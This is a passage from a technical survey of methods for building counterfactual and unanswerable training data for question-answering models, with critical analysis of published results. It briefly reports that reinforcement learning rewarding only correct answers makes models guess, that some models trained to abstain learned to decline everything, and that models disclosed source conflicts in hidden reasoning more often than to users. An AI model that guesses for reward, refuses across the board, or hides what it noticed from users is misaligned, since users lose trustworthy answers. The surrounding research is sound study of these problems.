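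The swaps helped weaker models most. RoBERTa-large and ALBERT-large, which started at 88.8 and 85.2 F1, gained almost nothing. The gains were largest on TyDi QA, where adding 880 questions with opposites swapped raised BERT-large from 54.4 to 63.7 F1. About 49% of the test questions have no answer, so a model that always predicted "no answer" would score about 49, barely below the unaugmented model. This makes the 9.3-point rise less impressive, as does the lack of a control with 880 additional ordinary questions.

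### Matching old questions with new passages

In *AGent*, Tran, Do and colleagues (2023) kept the question unchanged and looked for a closely related passage that doesn't answer it, so a model can't reject the question for clumsy wording.

A search through SQuAD produced 975,520 pairs of a question and a similar passage. Six models (BERT, RoBERTa and SpanBERT, each in two sizes) then tried to answer the questions, and the program kept the 89,432 pairs for which at least two models gave an answer. This filter keeps unanswerable questions that fool models, but it also keeps questions that the passage does answer. To remove those, Tran and colleagues labelled 200 pairs by hand and set a cut-off on the models' confidence strict enough to reject every answerable pair among them. This left 50,404 pairs. Three experts checked a sample of 100 and judged 6% to be answerable. For a similar set made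 from HotpotQA, the figure was 5%.

Low noise did not make the training generalize. The table gives the average F1 of the six model types on three groups of questions.

| Training data | SQuAD, answerable | SQuAD 2.0, unanswerable | AGent, unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | 84.6 | 79.2 | 49.4 |
| SQuAD plus AGent negatives | 87.0 | 29.6 | 81.4 |

Each training set prepared the models for its own kind of unanswerable question but left them weak on the other kind. The AGent test is somewhat biased because it consists of questions that had already fooled models of the same six types. The human-written questions were not selected this way, and the AGent-trained models still answered about 70% of those they should have declined. The models had apparently learned to notice when a passage is about something slightly different, but had learned much less well to notice a changed word in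 a question that otherwise fits the passage.

Training on unanswerable questions can also make a model decline to answer because of a spelling mistake. Tran and colleagues misspelt up to four words in SQuAD's answerable questions. With the most misspellings, RoBERTa-base scored 71.9 F1 after training on the original SQuAD alone, 56.8 after training on SQuAD 2.0 and 34.5 after training on AGent. They left the cause for later work. The models may have learned to decline when an important word in the question is missing from the passage, as a misspelt word would be.

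### Whether large language models decline

Large language models can decline to answer in ordinary words, without a special marker, but they often fail to do so. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets, including SQuAD 2.0. It separated questions with missing context from those with false premises, and most models had trouble with both. Larger versions of Llama were hardly better at declining than smaller ones. Telling the models when to decline helped but did not make them reliable. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested, which included GPT-4o, o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

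Extra training in step-by-step reasoning made the problem worse. Two reasoning models declined to answer 24% less often on average than the ordinary models they were built from, and often invented the missing information. Their written reasoning sometimes expressed doubt, but they still gave a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise found that reasoning models register internally that a problem can't be solved but fail to decline.

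These tests mostly measure how often a model declines to answer, which can be misleading because a model may decline out of general caution. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) avoids this by asking each question twice, once with the correct answer among the options and once without it. Across eight models and 194 scientific questions, removing the correct answer raised the rate of declining by only 5.05 percentage points on average. With the correct answer present, the rate ranged from 0 to 63% across models, so differences in caution between models were far larger than the average effect of removing the answer. The test used a single prompt and multiple-choice questions, and models may behave differently when they write their own answers.

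Several groups have tried to train models to decline questions they cannot answer. *Abstain-R1* (2026) trains a model with three billion parameters on a roughly equal mix of answerable and unanswerable questions. When a question is unanswerable, the model has to decline and then state what is missing or ask for it, which addresses the weakness of a bare "no answer" label. *TIAR* (2026) uses reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good responses, and reports that a model with eight billion parameters came closer to GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at declining. For comparison, it also tested a model of the same size trained with an older method, R-Tuning. That model declined 60.7% of the mathematics problems with missing information but only 45.6% of the questions with false premises. The figures come from different datasets, but they suggest that training can help more with one kind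 of question than the other.

Reinforcement learning can also cause the problem, for much the same reason that the original SQuAD did. If only a correct answer earns a reward, a guess with any chance of success has a higher expected reward than declining. In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and c for declining, with c between 0 and 1. Declining then has the higher expected reward whenever the chance of being right is below c. Models trained with standard methods sometimes learned to decline everything, so Arora and colleagues changed the objective to keep some incentive to solve the problem. On AIME, a mathematics competition, the most cautious setting cut wrong answers from 79.1% to 8.9% and lowered correct answers by 3.1 percentage points. Those problems all have answers, however, so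 the model learned to judge whether it could solve a problem, which is a different skill from judging whether a passage contains the answer.

The gains from this kind of training are not yet consistent. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B on factual questions with reinforcement learning and found no reliable improvement. A separate program that learned which of the model's answers to accept did better. On TriviaQA, it raised the share of questions answered from 20.2% to 30.9% and lowered the share of those answers that were wrong from 23.0% to 14.5%.

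## Changing the passage instead of the question

A program that edits a question has to find the new answer or confirm that the passage doesn't contain one. Editing the passage avoids this step. The program keeps the question, replaces the answer wherever it occurs in the passage, and records the replacement as correct. If a passage names Trent Cotchin as Richmond's captain, the program can change the name to Steve Morris and record "Steve Morris" as the correct answer to the same question. Retrieve-Generate-Filter instead has to find a real passage about another captain.

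The drawback is that the new passage is false, so it may contradict a true answer that the language model learned during training. These examples therefore test whether the model answers from the passage or from memory, which edited questions mostly don't test.

### Choosing a replacement

The usual method is entity substitution. *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues, 2021) applies it to Natural Questions and NewsQA. A program first sorts answers into five types (people, dates, numbers, organisations and places) and discards questions whose answers fit none. It then picks a replacement for each answer in one of four ways. The examples below come from a passage in which Saint Peter guards the gates of heaven.

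| Replacement | Example | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Random answer of the same type from the same dataset | Mary Quant | Whether the model follows the passage |
| Random answer of a different type | The United Nations | Whether the model accepts nonsense |
| Person with a chosen level of fame, judged by Wikipedia page views | John Wayne | Whether fame affects the result |
| Another name for the same person or thing | Simon Peter | Whether a harmless change disturbs the model |

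Longpre and colleagues checked 80 to 100 examples of most kinds by marking the answer in the passage themselves. For random replacements of the same type, their answer matched the recorded one 82% of the time, compared with 91% for unaltered passages. About half of the errors were therefore probably already in the dataset.

The program's mistakes can be strange. In one altered passage, "El Pollo Loco" means "Chile" instead of "The Crazy Chicken". Another describes the "His Airness River", apparently because the program confused the river Jordan with the basketball player Michael Jordan.

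### How often models repeated the old answer

Longpre and colleagues tested only questions that a model had answered correctly with the original passage. If p_o is the share of altered passages for which the model still gives the old answer, and p_s is the share for which it gives the new one, the memorisation ratio is

M_R = p_o / (p_o + p_s)

In one example, the altered passage says that the United States declared war on Taiwan in 1917, and the model still answers "Germany". A T5 model trained on Natural Questions rarely gave the new answer for more than half of the altered passages. It repeated the old answer for up to 20% of them, and a model trained on NewsQA did so for up to 75%.

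The ratio leaves out the many replies that match neither answer. On Natural Questions training examples, the ratio was 29.5%. If the model gave the old answer 20% of the time, it must have given the new one about 48% of the time, so nearly a third of its replies matched neither. In a sample of 40 such replies, almost half were invented answers that did not appear in the passage, and a fifth were rewordings of the old or new answer. Even when a name was replaced with an alias, at least 15% of replies matched neither name. Some failures therefore come from sensitivity to wording rather than memory.

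Familiar answers caused most of the repetition. The ratio was 27.1% on development questions whose answers also occurred in the training data and 1.5% on the others. It also rose with model size. On questions with familiar answers, it was below 15% for a model with 60 million parameters and at least 50% for one with 11 billion.

The models were trained on passages that a search system had found, and the ratio was also higher when those passages were less relevant. A likely reason is that a model can't learn to read an answer from a passage that doesn't contain it, so it can only get the training question right by memorising the answer. Training on passages known to contain the answer almost eliminated the problem. So did using a model that could only copy phrases from the passage, although that model still gave a wrong phrase at least 15% of the time.

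Systems that read several passages at once have the same weakness. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) reports that models still showed 2 to 15% memorisation when every passage was altered, and that they favoured the original answer when only some passages were.

### Training on altered passages

Longpre and colleagues then added altered passages to the training data, making it a quarter larger. The exact match scores are for unaltered passages.

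| Test questions | Memorisation ratio | Exact match |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, training set | 29.5% → 2.6% | 70.9 → 64.9 |
| Natural Questions, answer seen in training | 27.1% → 1.9% | 62.7 → 64.2 |
| Natural Questions, answer not seen in training | 1.5% → 0.0% | 32.9 → 40.0 |
| NewsQA | 9.3% → 0.6% | 21.4 → 25.8 |

The lower score on the training set matters little, since some of the earlier score came from memorised answers. The gains on unfamiliar answers and on NewsQA are more useful, because they were measured on unaltered passages.

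It is less clear that the false answers produced those gains. Every altered passage contains its recorded answer, but many of the retrieved passages do not, so adding the altered passages also gave the model more training in finding answers in the text. Extra copies of the same passages with their true answers might have produced some of the improvement. Entity substitution is still used to create training data. *Faithfulness-QA* (2026) uses it for systems that answer from retrieved documents.

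### What following the passage leaves untested

Altered passages can reveal that a model ignores the passage, but not that it ignores most of the question. Suppose a model returns the name nearest the word "captain". It will answer "Trent Cotchin" for the original passage and "Steve Morris" for the altered one, and the test will count both as correct. A model trained on altered passages can therefore still use the shortcut that Jia and Liang exposed, and editing the question tests for it better.

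A system should not always follow the passage. It should follow an updated page that names a new captain, but not a vandalized page. Entity substitution labels both cases the same way, so it rewards a model for accepting whatever text it receives.

Longpre and colleagues tried nonsensical replacements. When a word or name replaced a number or date in a familiar example, the model gave the original answer at least 83% of the time. They suggest that this behaviour may give some protection against misinformation, even though it counts as a failure when the replacement is plausible.

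### Asking for both answers

A model can avoid choosing between memory and the passage by reporting both answers. In *DisentQA*, Aharoni, Neeman and colleagues (2022) trained T5 models to give two answers to each question, one from the passage and one from memory. For the question of which country borders both Belarus and Romania, they replaced "Ukraine" with "Brazil" in the passage, so the correct answers were "Brazil" from the passage and "Ukraine" from memory.

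They also paired questions with an empty passage or a random one. In those cases the passage answer was "unanswerable", but the memory answer stayed the same. The table shows the accuracy of the passage answer for a model with 11 billion parameters.

| Training examples | Original passages | Altered passages |
|---|---|---|
| Original only | 79.34 | 66.81 |
| Plus altered passages | 80.73 | 79.63 |
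| Plus empty and random passages | 80.81 | 69.30 |
| Plus all three kinds | 78.32 | 84.98 |
| Plus all three kinds, with two answers | 78.10 | 84.91 |

Asking for a second answer had almost no drawback, and the two kinds of added example worked best together. Adding altered passages to the two-answer model's training data raised the share of random passages it recognised as unhelpful from 35.60% to 99.49%. Random passages are easy to reject, however, and Aharoni and colleagues note that more closely related ones would be a harder test.

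The separation was incomplete. With all three kinds of example, the model gave two identical answers for 18.46% of altered passages, although the answers should always have differed. In a passage about the founder of psychoanalysis, the program had changed "Sigmund Freud" to "Robert Remak", and the model gave "Austrian neurologist Robert Remak" as both answers.

The memory answer also depended on the passage. It was correct 31.14% of the time with an empty passage and 44.69% with an altered one, but the two figures should be the same if the answer came only from the model's weights. Aharoni and colleagues suggest that the model uses hints from the altered passage. The training data encourage this because the correct memory answer for an altered passage is always the name that the program removed, so a model can learn to guess that name from the surrounding text.

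The model may also have learned to recognise edited text. It scored almost seven points higher on altered passages than on originals, and Aharoni and colleagues mention slightly unnatural wording as a possible reason.

### How CoffeQA rewrites and checks a passage

Later work replaced the simple swap with a language model that can adjust the rest of the sentence. Kehelella and Dutta (2026), in *CoffeQA*, used altered passages for distillation, in which a small "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher". They wanted the student to learn from between 16 and 256 examples. GPT-4o-mini, a model from 2024, prepares each altered passage in three steps:

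1. It classifies the answer as a person, place, organisation, date or number. The program discards anything else.
2. It proposes a similar but different answer of the same type.
3. It rewrites the passage to support the new answer, changing as little as possible.

The teacher then checks the result. Let q be the question, c′ the altered passage, a′ the intended new answer and â the answer the teacher gives after reading c′. The score, called Context Following Difficulty, is

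CFD = [L(a′ | q, c′) / L(a′ | q)] / [F1(â, a′) + δ]

L is the teacher's loss on the new answer, which is low when the teacher assigns that answer a high probability. The top of the fraction compares the loss with and without the passage, so it is small when the passage makes the new answer much more likely. The bottom measures how well the teacher's own answer matches the intended one, and δ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The program keeps an example if its score is 0.3 or less.

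Two cases with invented numbers show how this works, ignoring δ:

- **Accepted.** The loss on "Steve Morris" is 5.0 without the passage and 0.5 with it, a ratio of 0.1. The teacher answers "Steve Morris", so F1 is 1. The score is 0.1 / 1 = 0.1.
- **Rejected.** The teacher already considers another replacement name fairly likely. The loss is 1.2 without the passage and 0.6 with it, a ratio of 0.5. The teacher again gives the intended answer, but the score is 0.5 / 1 = 0.5.

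Both would have passed an ordinary round-trip check. The second fails on its CFD score because the teacher might have given the same answer with little help from the passage. If the teacher still gives the old answer, F1 is normally 0 and the score is very large.

The check can therefore discard a correctly altered passage because the teacher failed to follow it. Such failures can be common, as the Qwen2.5 teacher scored 76.37 F1 on ordinary TriviaQA passages but only 32.22 when random answers of the same type replaced the true ones. Filtering with this teacher would tend to remove the examples in which memory is hardest to override, so the student would get less practice with them.

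Kehelella and Dutta also offer a geometric argument for using pairs. They represent passages as points in space and define a model's boundary as the points where the old and new answers are equally likely. If the teacher and student agree on both versions of a passage, each must switch answers somewhere on the line between them. Those two switching points can be no further apart than the two versions are. This leads to the bound

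d_H(M_t, M_s) ≤ α + ε

Here M_t and M_s are the teacher's and student's boundaries, and d_H is the greatest distance from any point on one boundary to the nearest point on the other. α is the largest distance between two versions of a passage, and ε is the furthest any boundary point lies from a switching point. The bound is useful only if ε is small, which requires pairs spread along the whole boundary. But each boundary belongs to one question and two particular answers, and CoffeQA makes only one pair per question. The argument is a reason to think a pair might help, but it doesn't establish that the bound is tight in practice.

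### Results with an equal number of examples

Kehelella and Dutta compared training sets of equal size. The ordinary method used the k examples on which the teacher was least certain, measured by the gap between its two most likely choices for each piece of the answer. CoffeQA used the k/2 least certain examples and an altered version of each. The students were T5-Base and a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters. The table gives average F1 with the ordinary method and with CoffeQA.

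| Test | T5 | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Five in-domain datasets | 66.42 → 69.27 | 66.21 → 67.72 |
| Three out-of-domain datasets | 53.35 → 54.52 | 57.09 → 57.77 |
| In-domain datasets with altered passages | 66.72 → 69.55 | 49.23 → 53.55 |

In the out-of-domain test, the student models trained on Natural Questions and then answered questions from DROP, DuoRC (about film plots) and RelationExtraction (about facts in Wikipedia). The average gains were only about one point for T5 and two-thirds of a point for Qwen2.5. With 16 training examples, CoffeQA lowered the Qwen2.5 student's score on all three datasets, and its average fell from 58.88 to 58.11. The same student also lost about one point of exact match on SQuAD and HotpotQA, but gained four on NewsQA. Half of the 16 examples were altered copies, and the remaining eight original questions may have been too few.

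The choice of baseline is a bigger problem. In a separate test, Kehelella and Dutta found that the examples a teacher is least certain about are poor training material. Students trained on 100 ordinary examples averaged 65.99 F1 when the examples came from the least certain third, and 72 to 73 when they came from the other two-thirds. CoffeQA's T5 student averaged 67.98 with 128 examples. The two experiments may not match exactly, but choosing easier ordinary examples appears to help more than adding altered passages.

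Scores from the ordinary method also fell as the training set grew. The T5 student's average exact match dropped from 61.88 with 16 of the least certain examples to 55.56 with 256. CoffeQA replaces half of these harmful examples with ones that the teacher can answer, and this swap alone could raise the score. A fairer control would replace the same half with ordinary examples that are easy for the teacher.

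Qwen2.5 shows a larger gain on the altered-passage test, 4.32 points, which fits the aim of teaching a student to use the passage. The T5 student scored about the same on altered and ordinary passages, while its teacher lost 7 to 14 points on four of the five datasets. The student may have memorized fewer answers because it is smaller. But the T5 result is harder to trust because, with 128 examples, the published scores for agreement between student and teacher are identical to two decimal places in the two tests, which suggests a copying error in at least one table.

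Kehelella and Dutta tested the CFD score by removing it. Altered passages still improved on the ordinary method without this check, but those checked with the score generally helped more, most clearly with 32 to 128 examples. On TriviaQA, a threshold of 0.1 gave almost no gain, while 0.2 to 0.3 worked best. Because they removed the whole score, the experiment doesn't show whether the loss ratio adds anything to a simple comparison of answers.

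The restriction to five answer types excludes a large part of the data. The teacher trained on 93,663 Natural Questions examples, but the student could use only 34,383 of them. For TriviaQA, the number fell from 55,519 to 4,415. The in-domain tests were restricted in the same way, so the results provide little evidence about performance on questions that need a yes or no, a description or a reason.

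### Large language models and false passages

*FaithEval* (2024) brought this kind of test to large language models. One of its three parts gives models passages that contradict common sense or well-known facts and counts an answer as correct if it follows the passage. *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations* (2025) lists scores of 50.9% for GPT-4o-mini, 41.2% for GPT-4 Turbo and 73.9% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Llama 3.1 scored 68.5% with 8 billion parameters and 55.2% with 70 billion, which fits the earlier finding that larger models rely more on memory, though two sizes of Gemma 2 scored the same.

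In many settings, newer models almost always follow a document that contradicts what they learned in training. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026), GPT-5.5 did so 98.2% of the time when the conflict arose in a single message and 84.0% when it developed over several turns. Gemini followed the document at least 96% of the time in both settings, but only 11.8% when instructed to rely on what it had learned in training. A single percentage is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the model's instructions.

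The plausibility of the passage matters as much as the instructions. In *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) gave five recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, documents supporting plausible wrong answers to questions in psychology, economics and health. They kept only questions that every model answered correctly at least 80% of the time without a document. The models usually adopted the document's wrong answer, but they mostly resisted FaithEval's more obviously false passages. A model may therefore score low on FaithEval because it noticed an absurd claim, rather than because it failed to read the passage.

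Rewriting a passage can also change more than the answer. *MemoReason* (2026) points out that regenerated passages may have a different sentence structure or put the evidence in a different place, either of which could change a model's score. It instead fills the same templates with real or fictitious facts, so the documents and questions otherwise stay the same.

Luo and colleagues count adopting a false answer without comment as a failure, whereas the same answer earns full marks in FaithEval. They also checked whether responses told the user about the conflict, which resembles DisentQA's idea of reporting both answers. Only about a third mentioned the conflict to the user. Gemini and the two open-weight models mentioned the conflict considerably more often in their written reasoning, which many chat interfaces hide, than in the explanation they gave the user.

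## Prompting a large language model to write the new questions

Retrieve-Generate-Filter relies on a question-writing model trained on Natural Questions, which tends to repeat the kinds of question found in that dataset. By 2023, general-purpose language models could write a question about a passage given a single example. In CATFOOD, Sachdeva and colleagues kept that method's search step but prompted large language models for the questions and answers. They expected this to produce more varied questions and thought the variety would help a small model on unfamiliar data.

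The study compared six generators with 6 to 20 billion parameters: GPT-JT, GPT-NeoxT, LLaMA, Alpaca (LLaMA further trained to follow instructions), Flan-T5-XXL and Flan-UL2. Computing costs ruled out larger models. Newer models have long since replaced all six.

### From a passage to a question and answer

CATFOOD makes each new triple in four steps:

1. REALM, the search system from the older method, finds passages related to an original SQuAD question.
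2. A T5 model writes a trial question for each passage. The program keeps the passage whose trial question has the smallest edit distance from the original.
3. The large language model receives an instruction, the original triple as an example, and the new passage. It writes a new question and answer.
4. If the output is empty or too short, the program tries again with a different random seed, up to three times in all.

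Four of the generators write the question and answer together. The two Flan models write the question first, then answer it using a second prompt that allows the reply "I don't know".

The original question serves only as an example of the format, and the prompt doesn't include an instruction to make a small change to it. No step checks that the new answer differs from the old one. Some of the results are therefore not counterfactual examples in the usual sense. Given a question about how many aircraft Britain produced in 1940, LLaMA generated one about how much food the country produced during the war. Flan-UL2 turned a question about Lionel Messi's goal total in all competitions into one about how many goals he scored in his career, which is nearly a paraphrase.

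Flan-UL2 then classifies each passage as relevant or irrelevant to the question and answer. This filter wrongly rejected some good questions, such as one about an anniversary of the Cunard shipping line whose passage mentioned several dates. To recover them, three language models, apparently copies of the generator with different random seeds, answer the rejected questions. The program restores a triple of question, passage and answer if at least two of the models give the recorded answer. Triples that pass the relevance filter skip this agreement check, which Retrieve-Generate-Filter requires every triple to pass.

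### How many questions survive, and how many are correct

| Generator | Question and answer | Triples written | Triples kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-JT | Together | 73,000 | 45,000 |
| LLaMA | Together | 67,000 | 47,000 |
| Alpaca | Together | 63,000 | 50,000 |
| GPT-NeoxT | Together | 76,000 | 44,000 |
| Flan-T5-XXL | In turn | 72,000 | 66,000 |
| Flan-UL2 | In turn | 74,000 | 71,000 |

Sachdeva and colleagues take the Flan models' higher yield as a sign that writing in two steps produces better triples. The rescue vote is another possible explanation, because it restored 90 to 95% of the two-step triples that the relevance filter had rejected. Flan-UL2 lost only about 3,000 triples in the end and Flan-T5-XXL about 6,000. Taken literally, these figures mean that the filter first rejected at least 30,000 triples from Flan-UL2 and 60,000 from Flan-T5-XXL, so the high yield reflects a lenient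 second check as much as good writing.

The restored triples can't have been very bad, however. One graduate student judged 50 examples from each of four sources and found faults in fewer than 5% of those from LLaMA and Flan-UL2, compared with about 20% of those from Retrieve-Generate-Filter. That is at most two examples out of 50 for each model, so the true rate could be as high as 14%, but chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference between two and ten. The student did not assess the output of GPT-JT, Alpaca or Flan-T5-XXL.

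The prompted model's noise rate may be lower partly because it can choose whichever answer is easiest to ask about, and not only because it is more skilled. The older question generator has to write a question for an answer that REALM has already chosen. Choosing the answer freely makes a correct triple more likely, but it also makes the new question less closely related to the original.

### Accuracy on unfamiliar datasets

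Sachdeva and colleagues trained RoBERTa-base on SQuAD with each set of added questions and tested it on six other datasets, including Jia and Liang's set of SQuAD passages with distracting sentences. The table gives EM scores averaged over three random seeds.

| Added questions | Distracting sentences | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | Natural Questions | NewsQA | BioASQ | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
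| None | 66.60 | 39.09 | 48.16 | 41.94 | 42.21 | 47.93 | – |
| Retrieve-Generate-Filter | 65.97 | 44.98 | 52.88 | 46.22 | 43.01 | 50.50 | 2.94 |
| GPT-JT | 67.19 | 47.40 | 51.21 | 47.08 | 42.12 | 52.59 | 3.61 |
| LLaMA | 67.57 | 48.13 | 51.68 | 48.80 | 42.35 | 51.68 | 4.05 |
| Alpaca | 66.59 | 41.79 | 51.88 | 44.79 | 42.48 | 49.56 | 1.86 |
| GPT-NeoxT | 68.07 | 46.96 | 53.14 | 47.80 | 41.99 | 53.19 | 4.20 |
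| Flan-T5-XXL | 67.15 | 42.91 | 53.52 | 48.05 | 42.70 | 49.29 | 2.95 |
| Flan-UL2 | 68.09 | 45.40 | 53.70 | 48.88 | 42.99 | 51.33 | 4.08 |

GPT-NeoxT gave the largest average gain, 4.20 points, 1.26 more than Retrieve-Generate-Filter gave. By F1, Flan-UL2 gave the largest gain, 4.42 points, compared with 2.82 for Retrieve-Generate-Filter. Scores on SQuAD itself changed by less than 0.6 points.

The advantage depends on the generator. Flan-T5-XXL did no better on average than Retrieve-Generate-Filter, and Alpaca did worse. GPT-JT, LLaMA and Alpaca did worse than the older method on HotpotQA. On NewsQA, none of the six beat it, and GPT-JT and GPT-NeoxT scored slightly below the model with no added questions. Sachdeva and colleagues suggest that NewsQA questions require combining several sentences, and that a generator can't learn to write such questions from SQuAD's simpler ones. The differences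 on NewsQA are small, though, and both Flan models were slightly ahead by F1.

Apart from NewsQA, the smallest gains came on the passages with distracting sentences, which are designed to test for the word-matching shortcut. GPT-NeoxT's questions raised the score on these passages by 1.47 points and Retrieve-Generate-Filter's lowered it by 0.63, while several of the gains on TriviaQA exceeded 7 points. If the added questions had mainly taught RoBERTa to give up that shortcut, the improvement should have been clearest on the passages with distracting sentences. The results fit better with RoBERTa having benefited from practice on a wider range of subjects and phrasings.

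The experiment can't separate these explanations because it has no control that trained RoBERTa on an equal number of ordinary questions from random passages. The added sets made the training data 50 to 100% larger, which also meant more training steps, since every run made five passes through its data. Paranjape and colleagues found that questions from random passages lowered T5-large's out-of-domain scores, but they used a different question generator and training set.

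### Whether variety explains the gain

Sachdeva and colleagues measured how far each new question was from its original in four ways:

- **Self-BLEU** measures how many short sequences of words the two questions share. A lower score means more variety.
- **Edit distance** is counted here in characters and expressed as a fraction. A higher score means more variety.
- **SBERT similarity** compares vectors that represent the meaning of each question. A lower score means more variety.
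- **Semantic equivalence** is the probability, according to a model trained on natural language inference, that each question implies the other. A lower score means more variety.

The first two concern wording and the last two meaning. The table sets them beside the average EM gain.

| Added questions | Self-BLEU | Edit distance | SBERT similarity | Semantic equivalence | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
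| Retrieve-Generate-Filter | 0.31 | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 2.94 |
| GPT-JT | 0.26 | 0.67 | 0.48 | 0.46 | 3.61 |
| LLaMA | 0.28 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 4.05 |
| Alpaca | 0.27 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 1.86 |
| GPT-NeoxT | 0.24 | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.46 | 4.20 |
| Flan-T5-XXL | 0.19 | 0.71 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 2.95 |
| Flan-UL2 | 0.19 | 0.71 | 0.41 | 0.40 | 4.08 |

The last measure is doubtful because its value appears to be 0.54 for pairs of unrelated SQuAD questions, which would make two random questions more equivalent than most questions and their counterfactuals. Inference models are also trained to compare statements, and it is unclear what it means for one question to imply another.

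Sachdeva and colleagues write that the improvements correlate with variety. Across the seven sets in the table, the correlations between variety and the average gain are in the expected direction but weak, between about 0.2 and 0.5. With only seven sets, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.75 to be statistically significant by the usual test.

Two pairs of generators count against the claim, because something other than variety must explain why the gains differ within each pair. Flan-T5-XXL and Flan-UL2 have almost identical scores on all four measures and produced sets of similar size, yet their gains differ by 1.13 points, which is nearly as large as GPT-NeoxT's lead over Retrieve-Generate-Filter. LLaMA and Alpaca are also close on the first three measures, but their gains differ by 2.19 points.

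Cleaner labels may explain why LLaMA and Flan-UL2, which have the lowest measured noise rates, both beat the older method by more than a point. At a noise rate of 20%, the 87,000 triples from Retrieve-Generate-Filter would include about 17,000 faulty ones, while LLaMA's 47,000 would include fewer than 2,400 at its measured rate. The missing noise rates for Alpaca and Flan-T5-XXL would be the most informative, since high rates would explain why their questions helped less despite similar variety. Correcting the labels in the older set and retraining RoBERTa would also test this explanation.

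The generator's knowledge may matter too. Sachdeva and colleagues attribute GPT-NeoxT's strong result on BioASQ to the medical papers in its training data. The passages came from Wikipedia, so this knowledge could affect only which questions it generated and which answers it selected. Several generators had also been trained on question answering tasks, so their questions might resemble those in the test sets. Knowledge alone can't explain the gap between LLaMA and Alpaca, because Alpaca is a fine-tuned version of LLaMA.

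The number of triples doesn't explain the newer method's lead, since GPT-NeoxT had the smallest set and the largest gain, while Retrieve-Generate-Filter had the largest set and one of the smallest gains. The unequal sizes still make the comparison less controlled, because a larger set gives its faulty triples more weight relative to SQuAD. Drawing the same number of triples from each generator would have removed this problem.

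The claim about variety also seems to contradict Paranjape and colleagues' finding that close questions were more useful for training than distant ones. But they measured pairwise consistency, whereas Sachdeva and colleagues measured accuracy on unfamiliar datasets and did not report consistency. Close variations could help more with near-identical questions, while varied ones could help more with new subjects.

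### Predicting which answers are wrong

Sachdeva and colleagues also tested calibration, which is how well a system's confidence matches its chance of being right. They trained a small classifier on 500 examples to predict whether RoBERTa's answer was correct, using only RoBERTa's confidence. On TriviaQA, the classifier's AUC (the chance that it ranks a random correct answer above a random wrong one) was 58.3% without added questions, 70.5% with questions from Retrieve-Generate-Filter, and 74.8% with questions from LLaMA. Retrieve-Generate-Filter, the older method, therefore achieved most of the gain that LLaMA did.

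A second measure improved much less. It averages underconfidence on correct predictions and overconfidence on wrong ones, so lower is better. Augmenting with LLaMA's questions reduced it from 0.539 to 0.507 on TriviaQA, about the same as the 0.5 that a system would score by always giving the same confidence. When the classifier also received features showing which words influenced each answer, augmentation slightly lowered its accuracy on TriviaQA and Natural Questions but still raised AUC.

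### CORE: retrieving words for an edit

*CORE* (Dixit, Paranjape and colleagues, 2022) gives better evidence about variety, though it was tested on sentiment analysis and natural language inference rather than question answering. This earlier method also combines a search with a large language model, but has the model edit the original example.

CORE needs a retriever that finds texts with the opposite label, since an ordinary one finds texts with the same meaning. Dixit and colleagues trained it on existing counterfactuals that people had written. For an original text q, its counterfactual p⁺ and paraphrases p⁻, the loss is

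L = −log [ e^s(q, p⁺) / (e^s(q, p⁺) + Σ e^s(q, p⁻)) ]

Here s measures the similarity of two texts' vectors. Lowering the loss moves a text closer to its counterfactual and further from its own paraphrases. GPT-3 then receives the original text, a list of words from the retrieved texts, the instructions that Kaushik and colleagues gave their crowdworkers, and four worked examples.

In one inference example, a speaker says that their taxes are "a hundred and thirty five", and the second sentence gives the amount as $135. GPT-3 was asked to make the second sentence contradict the first. Without the retriever, it wrote "My taxes are not $135." The retriever found a sentence about someone who spent over $2,000 on a computer she would probably never use. Given words from that sentence, GPT-3 wrote "My taxes are probably over $135."

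The CORE experiments, unlike those in CATFOOD, included controls of equal size. The table shows accuracy on sentiment tests after adding about 1,700 examples to the IMDb film reviews. The last column gives accuracy on the contrast sets that Gardner and colleagues wrote by hand.

| Added examples | Tweets | SST2 film reviews | Yelp reviews | IMDb contrast sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.30 | 84.63 | 90.04 | 81.35 |
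| Ordinary Amazon film reviews | 69.67 | 73.16 | 84.48 | 82.17 |
| Counterfactuals written by people | 75.77 | 88.19 | 91.31 | 86.68 |
| GPT-3 edits without retrieval | 75.90 | 88.41 | 92.31 | 83.40 |
| CORE | 78.12 | 90.82 | 92.01 | 84.63 |

CORE gained an average of 3.66 points on the three out-of-domain tests. GPT-3 without retrieval gained 2.22, so retrieval accounts for about 1.4 points. Oddly, a control that added 1,700 ordinary reviews, about 7% of the training set, lowered accuracy on SST2 by more than 11 points. That control may have been flawed, so the comparison with GPT-3 edits made without retrieval is safer.

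Retrieval mattered more for inference. On HANS, a test of word-overlap shortcuts, accuracy was 68.22% without added examples, 64.43% with GPT-3's own edits and 72.57% with CORE. GPT-3 used negation in 1,400 of its own edits but only 691 of those made with retrieved words. Repeated use of "not" could teach a model a new shortcut, that the word signals a contradiction. The gain also depended on which retriever was used. When Dixit and colleagues replaced theirs with an ordinary keyword search and kept the same editor, accuracy on HANS fell to 60.51%.

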